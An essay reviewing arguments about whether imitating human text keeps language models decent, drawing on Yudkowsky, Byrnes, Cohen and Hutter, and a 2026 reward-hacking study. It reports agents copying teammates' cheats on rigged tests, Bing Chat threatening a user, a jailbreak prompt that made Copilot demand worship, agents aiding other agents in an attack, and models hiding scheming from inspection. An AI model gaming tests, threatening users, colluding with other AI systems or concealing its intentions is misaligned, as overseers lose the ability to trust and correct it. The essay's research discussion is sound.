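In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that "imitator" is the wrong word for a language model because predicting what people write is harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as 15,251, 101, 151. Whoever made the page picked 101 and 151 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 15,251 first and has to factor it to predict 101. A model that could do this quickly with primes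 hundreds of digits long could break much of the encryption used online. Similarly, someone may spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, but the model has to predict each word on the spot.

The training loss keeps rewarding greater ability long after a model has reached the level of the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky also thinks it would be surprising if such a different task produced a mind that works like a human one. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your spelling mistakes doesn't necessarily make them. A good enough predictor could imitate you as an actress would, without sharing your limits or, presumably, your aims.

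Most critics accept the point about the training task but object to the conclusion about models. They argue that a system trained to predict text might still do so mostly by reproducing how people think, since that works for most text, while factoring huge numbers is very hard and rarely comes up. One critic suggested testing this by training models on scrambled text followed by the original. By varying how hard the scrambling is to undo, researchers should be able to see when a model learns a trick that no one used to write the text.

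Byrnes rejects the argument for a different reason. He thinks Yudkowsky has in mind the human kind of prediction, where you expect something and separately decide what to do about it. A pretrained model makes no such separate decision, because in the program that runs it, expecting the next token to be "a" and wanting it to be "a" are the same thing. Byrnes allows that a more complicated distinction might emerge inside the model. On this view, a base model has no motives apart from the parts it plays, whereas an actress has her own reasons for taking a part and can stop playing it.

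Belrose denied that any of this matters for safety. Belrose also doubted that brains separate expecting from wanting as cleanly as Byrnes thinks. People do confuse the two, as when someone believes a business will succeed mainly because they want it to.

If Byrnes is right, a base model has no hidden aims of its own behind the characters it writes. But it doesn't follow that the model has the aims of the people it imitates, since it can write both sides of a divorce, where the spouses' aims conflict.

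### Villains in the text

Byrnes makes a weaker claim than Cohen and Hutter, and only about current models. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that by copying human behaviour, models also acquire desires, habits and beliefs like those that produce it in people. He therefore thinks most of the kindness a model learns from people is genuine.

He gives the general reason in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an imagined debate with an optimist from February 2026. He sees only two ways that work in practice for an AI to find the actions needed to do something impressive. It can search for whatever achieves its goal, which makes it ruthless by default, or it can do what a skilled person would do. Imitators aren't ruthless by default because most of the people they imitate aren't.

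By the same reasoning, a model will sometimes behave as badly as people do. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a 2023 collection of screenshots, includes a conversation with a user who had published the chatbot's confidential rules. The chatbot called the user a potential threat and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you". After Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot, a widely shared prompt led it to call itself SupremacyAGI and order users to kneel and beg for mercy, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days.

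In 2025, Byrnes gave the Bing chatbot's death threats as an example of a model not generalising as a person would. By July 2026, he found the chatbot's craziness recognisably human, at least compared with the ruthlessness of newer models. Both descriptions are reasonable. Resentful people and jealous characters in novels make threats, but hardly anyone who answers questions for a search company threatens the customers.

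Knowing that a system will stay near the range of human conduct therefore gives only modest assurance. That range includes tyrants, and much of the training text is fiction, where murderers are much more common than in real life. An imitator also needs to match how often people do each thing. If one employee in 10,000 would sabotage a project after an insult, even a perfect copy would do it at the same rate, and a company that ran a million copies could expect 100 of them to commit sabotage if each were insulted once.

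### Copying a teammate's cheat

A language model also copies from the text in its context after training has ended. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents working on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead.

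When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. When a note added that an audit had overturned the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

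People also break rules more readily when they see others break them and get away with it, and research on this led Vaid to expect the same of models. A faithful copy of people would include their tendency to follow a crowd, and it might also respond to someone who objects. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to two. The warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

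Vaid's study is weaker evidence about what models learn from human text, because the agents were not trained during it. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. In one experiment, showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised the number who cheated from four in 60 to 12 in 60. Saying it came from a teammate whose work had passed made no difference, so some of the copying was probably just agents using a method that worked.

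The copying also didn't amount to much of a value, if a value has to last. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In larger networks, where cheating had spread between neighbours on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

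Training seems to matter a lot too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that in other researchers' experiments an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every model in Vaid's study learned from a vast amount of human text, but they ranged from nearly always copying to never copying, so imitation of people doesn't explain the differences on its own.

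### Staying close to a copy

Developers almost never release a pure imitator to the public. They train it further with reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy, and one might hope that the penalty keeps the system as safe as the imitator was.

Cohen and Hutter were themselves doubtful. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible, and they want regulators to restrict advanced systems that plan over the long term. They then examined the penalty with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), and concluded that it can fail when the reference copy only predicts what a trusted person would do.

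Suppose the trusted person would never forge a signature. If developers could measure an agent's drift from the person directly, an agent that forged one would face an infinite penalty. But an imitator with no data on the person in that situation can't be certain, and might give forgery a probability of 1%. The penalty for always forging is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and a large enough reward outweighs it. The imitator's uncertainty about people therefore allows the reinforcement learner to do things that no trusted person would.

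One alignment researcher came to reject an argument they used to give newcomers to the field: language models are only simulators, a little fine-tuning can't move them far from that, and developers could therefore safely build superhuman helpers from them. A system that can do valuable work beyond human ability has to deal with obstacles nobody has met before, which means choosing actions for their consequences. Today's models may be safe partly because they do so little of this, so their safety is weak evidence that systems that do much more of it would be safe.

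The researcher had also judged danger by how much reinforcement learning a model had received. Knowing whether someone follows a training plan helps you guess how well they run, but it helps very little if you already know they have just finished a marathon in under three hours. In the same way, any system that can carry out difficult original research must be good at pursuing goals, however little reinforcement learning it received.

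Critics replied that being able to pursue a goal when asked is different from having one fixed goal in every context, and that only the fixed goal is obviously dangerous. The researcher thinks goals that change with context are unstable, because someone who drops everything whenever they see ice cream does worse at everything else, will notice this, and will try to change. But most people live with inconsistent goals all their lives, so the pressure to make them consistent may be weak.

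After changing their mind, the researcher still thinks that a faithful simulation of a person would have that person's goals and would be safe if the person was. But nobody is trying to build one, because making models copy people that faithfully in unfamiliar situations would make them much less competent.

### How human-like a safe system has to be

The argument from imitation and a well-known argument for expecting disaster rely on much the same idea, that resemblance to people is the source of safety. According to the second argument, machine learning gives AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and a superintelligent system with such drives would take over and make a world that people find worthless.

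One philosopher who works on alignment finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange drives, but doubts that these drives will lead to disaster. An image classifier may label a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus, a mistake no person would make, and still be reliable with ordinary photographs. Strange drives lead to catastrophe only if they show up in the situations that matter and cause the system to grab power.

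On this view, people demand that an AI have exactly human values because they imagine it with unlimited power to remake the world, where a small flaw in its values could ruin everything. Few people would trust a human with that power either, so having human values wouldn't be enough to make an AI trustworthy with it. Developers could aim for something more modest, such as a system that follows instructions, refuses to take part in anything terrible, and doesn't resist correction. People are a poor model for accepting correction, since they strongly object to being shut down or brainwashed.

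The comparison with image classifiers may be too generous. People deliberately search for inputs that break chatbots, and a very capable agent might search for unusual opportunities by itself. Models already show signs of strangeness. In one transcript from OpenAI's tests, a model weighing whether to cheat kept repeating phrases such as "disclaim marinade". But if this transcript and the Bing episode count as evidence that models are alien, the many ordinary conversations in which chatbots behaved like reasonable human assistants count as evidence against it.

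Resemblance to people still has one practical advantage. People have a lifetime's experience of how others lie, lose their tempers and give in to temptation, and they can apply some of it to a system that fails in the same ways, but they have no such experience with one that fails in new ways.

### Beside the argument from human learning

The lifetime-learning argument has to show that a model learns values from reward roughly as a child does. The imitation argument doesn't, because it starts from what human adults already do. It also applies to part of the reward training. Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that the reward model in preference-based reinforcement learning learns the preferences of adults, which differ from innate drives. On his account, the innate drive behind laughter involves hormones and signals in an old part of the brain, while an adult's sense of humour is much more elaborate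 and develops around that drive. A reward model that predicts which jokes people prefer copies the adult sense of humour directly.

The imitation argument doesn't apply to reinforcement on checkable tasks, where the model isn't copying humans, and it weakens as models get more of their ability from sources other than human examples. It also doesn't explain what would keep a model decent in situations where it had no one to copy. The lifetime-learning argument is meant to explain this, since a person who has come to care about a friend will keep caring in situations that are new to both of them. If developers knew which rewards produce that kind of attachment, they could in principle use them to train a system that had never read human text.

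Sam Marks, who later helped develop the persona account, replied to Pope and Belrose by raising a problem with the comparison to human upbringing. People grow up needing to get along with others about as capable as themselves, which may be part of why they come to value cooperating with people. AI systems will probably deal mostly with other AI systems, so the same process might lead them to care about each other instead of about us.

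Imitation avoids part of this problem, because the people who wrote the training text had already grown up among other people. But human writing is also full of people being loyal to their own side, and a model could learn that loyalty without learning that humans are supposed to be its side. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack risked failing their own tasks to help the other agents.

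## Whether the reassurance lasts when models learn beyond human text

Training on human text is reassuring only while the model keeps drawing on that text. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that this can't last if AI is to go far beyond what humanity already knows. If language models always get most of their ability from imitation, he thinks they will stay fairly close to human knowledge until some other kind of AI overtakes them. If somebody gets language models to go much further, he argues, they must be learning from results, which will gradually wear away whatever they took from human text. He thinks a new kind of AI is more likely, but this makes little difference to his conclusion, because in both cases the most powerful systems end up choosing actions for their consequences.

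He expects such systems to be ruthless by default, even if their goals sound mild. When a system searches for whatever works best, "it's good if the person is happy" leads it to look for the surest way to make the person happy, which might be to drug them. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

A commenter asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and the pursuit of consequences were the only options. Byrnes answered that ordinary programming can also do impressive things, but that if another approach looked likely to produce superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. This is a reasonable guess about the state of the field, but it doesn't prove that no third option exists.

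### Centuries in a sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain why he thinks learning from results is unavoidable. The human brain has barely changed since 30,000 BC, yet people have since built science, industry and a world economy without any outside source of knowledge. Byrnes then imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human text. He doesn't think today's models would develop new sciences of their own.

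They would need continual learning, which Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models don't have it. If you explain something to a chatbot, it won't remember your explanation in a new conversation the next day unless its developers have added some kind of memory.

Byrnes thinks that storing new knowledge as text and rereading it when needed would not work for the models in the box. In the discussion of his March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes an experiment to show why. A model would be trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer. Eigenvectors make no sense until you understand matrices,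 and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to work all this out each time it writes a token. Its own notes don't help, because they are more text it doesn't understand. A person with the same books might need weeks, but her brain would change as she read.

One critic replied that a model could explain a new concept to itself in familiar words and use that explanation when it writes the next token. The critic suggested that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write notes that work well for it. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain such explanations. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about how much a model can understand in one pass. The critic also doubted that models would need this ability to automate AI research, because plenty of the remaining improvements require hardly any new concepts.

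If Byrnes is right about notes, the models have to change their own parameters, and there must be some way to choose which changes to keep. Human text can't guide that choice, because it contains nothing about a science that doesn't exist yet. The models could keep whatever seems right to them, but then their mistakes would build up. Suppose each new idea depends on the one before, and a model accepts a wrong idea one time in a hundred. The chance that 100 ideas are all sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 ideas it is about 0.004%. If some test catches 99% of the mistakes, the chance for 1,000 ideas rises to about 90%.

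So Byrnes concludes that a standard of success, such as whether a machine works, has to guide the learning. After enough centuries, that standard would have shaped nearly everything in the models' parameters, much as he expects reinforcement on checkable tasks to dilute a model's niceness today.

Mathematics is an awkward case for this argument. Byrnes told Liron that mathematicians built their subject more or less without outside feedback, by working out what made sense to them, which sounds a lot like keeping whatever seems right. He thinks it worked because people's brains learn by reinforcement and planning. Even so, their success means that a learner's own sense of what is right can be good enough to build on for centuries. A model's sense of what is right might be good enough too, if it were as reliable as a mathematician's.

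Real AI development also includes feedback from people. Another commenter suggested treating a series of models, rather than a single model, as the learner. Users complain about one version, people write about its failures, and its developers change the next one, so human judgment helps determine what is kept. Byrnes doubts this would still work with a large population of fast AI systems, because people couldn't check so much work and the systems might hide their intentions.

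### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

If imitation keeps models close to human knowledge, researchers should be able to see how close. Mathematics is a good field for testing this, because people can check whether an argument works even when they could not have found it.

The unit distance result in May was the first to impress many specialists. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called it a milestone, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

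In July came the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns functions built from polynomials that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. Each has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches space near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces an early version to 1884 and the current one to 1939. On 20 July, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, a language model that had been available to the public for only a few weeks:

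(x, y, z) → ((1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the function sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this with school algebra, although mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a function.

Byrnes distinguishes results like these from the invention of new concepts. He told Liron that Olympiad problems are supposed to be original, but tens of thousands are public and only so many techniques solve them, so a model can try twenty approaches until one works. He thinks a model might even come up with something like schemes, objects that transformed algebraic geometry in the twentieth century, but doubts that it could then work with the new idea for months and build further ideas on it. In July he made a similar point about the unit distance result,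 saying that mathematicians could follow it with concepts they already had.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) supports him to some extent, dividing AI's successes into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics, whose real product is human understanding. But that claim is about why people do mathematics, and it doesn't imply that models can't invent concepts.

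All of these results came after Byrnes set out the dilemma in February, and more followed his July remarks. In August, OpenAI reported solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and Anthropic published an attempt by Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years.

The Jacobian counterexample made it hard to maintain that models only ever go a small step beyond what people have done. It may still be true that they don't build new fields on their own concepts, since solving one famous problem is different from developing a science for centuries. But that limit is less reassuring than it was, because a model that only recombines human ideas can apparently do things that no person managed. When Liron asked whether a model would need the missing ability to take over the world, Byrnes said he didn't know.

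It would help to know how these models learned mathematics, but the companies have published little about it. If they learned it mostly by imitation, then imitation can teach more than Byrnes expected. If they learned it mostly through reinforcement on checkable tasks, which suit mathematics very well, then they have already learned a great deal from results, and we can ask whether their decency has faded as he predicts. The signs so far are mixed. Most conversations with chatbots are still friendly, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

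Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning made a model's reasoning unreadable in any language and the model was still decent. He says only that he might be confused if models began giving answers that their base models could not have reached in any number of attempts. The mathematical results could at most be evidence of this last kind.

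### Keeping a character while learning

Some commenters on Byrnes's essay accepted that models will need to learn continually, but not that this would make them ruthless. One thought a well-behaved model would more likely than not stay that way, though they were less sure about superintelligence. Their main proposal was for developers to continue character training, which teaches a model to act as a particular kind of person, for as long as the model learns.

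Making character training a fixed share of each year's data would at least stop its proportion from shrinking to nothing. Suppose a model starts with 6 trillion tokens of human text and then learns from 1 trillion tokens of its own work every year. After 100 years, human text makes up only about 6% of everything it has learned from. But if character training is 5% of each year's data, it remains 5% of the new material however long this continues.

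Byrnes found the idea interesting but didn't think it would work. As he understands it, character training relies on the model being more likely to behave honestly after a statement such as "I will be honest" than without one. Developers collect the better answers and train the model to give them without the statement. The benefit is roughly

gain = chance of honesty with the statement − chance of honesty without it

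If the chances are 99% and 90%, the training can gain about nine percentage points. But a statement like "I'm going to be honest" only helps because people who write it usually mean it. If everyone on the internet had always followed it with a lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. Byrnes argues that the further a model moves from human text, the less reason we have to expect its words to keep their human meaning.

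The shipping experiment comes close to testing this. After only a few examples that favoured profit, a model still endorsed its charter in conversation but mostly chose profit. Byrnes fears this kind of mismatch between words and conduct.

However, that training directly set profit against the charter. A model that spends a year on geometry has no obvious reason to start using "honest" differently. In the experiments on political opinions, a model's stance changed mainly when its training data contained a clear contrast on that topic. The concern should probably be how often the new learning rewards a model for saying one thing and doing another, not how far the model moves from human text. A model that learned from results for centuries would presumably meet many such situations, unless its developers were very good at designing tasks.

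Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's honesty starts at 95% and each round of learning from results removes 1% of what remains. Suppose also that character training restores a fixed fraction of the gap between the current level and 100%. If Byrnes is right, character training depends on the remaining honesty too, so the fraction it restores shrinks as honesty falls instead of staying fixed.

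| Character training in each round | Honesty after 100 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 5% |
| Gives back 4% of the gap | 80% | 80% |
| Gives back 4% of the gap × current honesty | 76% | 75% |
| Gives back 0.5% of the gap × current honesty | 42% | 12% |

Even when character training depends on how much honesty remains, honesty can settle at a high level. It disappears only if the training is too weak to keep up with the losses. So Byrnes's objection shows how character training could fail, but not that it will. The experiments so far don't show which row is closest to reality. Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but only through a single stage, which is far less than centuries of training.

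Developers could use a fixed older copy of the model to judge the newer one. Byrnes thinks strong training against a fixed judge would eventually find answers that the judge wrongly rates highly, while gentle training could not correct a model that had drifted far.

The same commenter thought people also protect their values just by interpreting new experiences through them. Someone who values honesty sets honest goals, gets better at achieving them, and notices when a success clashes with what they care about. This resembles Turner's view that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it. If a model usually succeeds by honest work, success should strengthen its honesty. But when an honest solution would usually fail, as in the rigged programming tests, the same mechanism strengthens whatever the model does instead.

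The commenter gave learning from surprise as an example of learning that is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. People often learn from things they didn't expect, such as a shop being closed on a Tuesday, and this seems unlikely to make anyone ruthless. Byrnes agreed, but said that such learning changes what you believe and doesn't determine what you do. His answer fits people better than language models because, on his own account, a model that learns to predict something also becomes more likely to produce it. If a model learned by predicting records of its work, it would therefore matter a lot whose behaviour was in them.

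### A longer life without social rewards

A model that kept learning from the results of its actions for as long as it existed would resemble the baby with the juice more closely than any model trained so far. One of the main objections to the lifetime-learning argument, that a language model gets its reward late and in small amounts, would be much weaker. Most of what the model knew might eventually come from its own experience.

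The argument would then apply to most of the model's learning, but it wouldn't necessarily reach the same conclusion. People also pursue consequences, and Byrnes thinks they avoid ruthlessness because evolution gave them social instincts. He imagines an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what she does. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would try to comfort the daughter. A commenter agreed that people care for others but thought the drive was often weak, since many people don't look after their dying parents.

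A model that learns from proofs and working software has no equivalent of this drive. In the table, a human social instinct is like character training that always restores 4% of the gap, because genes keep supplying the reward even if the person becomes less kind. Real character training might be closer to the rows where the correction weakens as the value weakens.

Another commenter doubted that kindness needs a special innate reward. On this view, people evolved to be trustworthy because others were good at spotting fakes, and it was easier to be a good friend than to keep pretending. Developers could put AI systems under similar pressure, and would have some advantages, since they can see everything a model does, look inside it and test it in invented situations.

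Byrnes replied that pretending isn't hard. People easily switch between talking about a character in a TV series and talking about the actor, and he thinks lying is tiring mainly because most of us feel bad about it. He also thinks looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem. If developers find a scheming model and start again with the same method, he expects the same result, and if they train against the warning sign, the model may learn to hide it. This is plausible, but his point about starting again assumes that the method reliably produces schemers, which the two of them were arguing about.

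Unlike a newborn, a model that begins with human text already has the concepts of friendship and betrayal, and it could use them to judge its own conduct as it learned. The commenter who defended character training suggested something like this, with the model regularly checking whether it still fits its original character. These checks would give the model its own substitute for social reward, although the model doing the checking would be changing too.

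Byrnes thinks there is probably a way to build a powerful AI that pursues consequences without being ruthless, and he is looking for one in how the human brain works. He calls the human case "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof". For all he knows, kindness might require growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, which he doesn't think is feasible for an AI.
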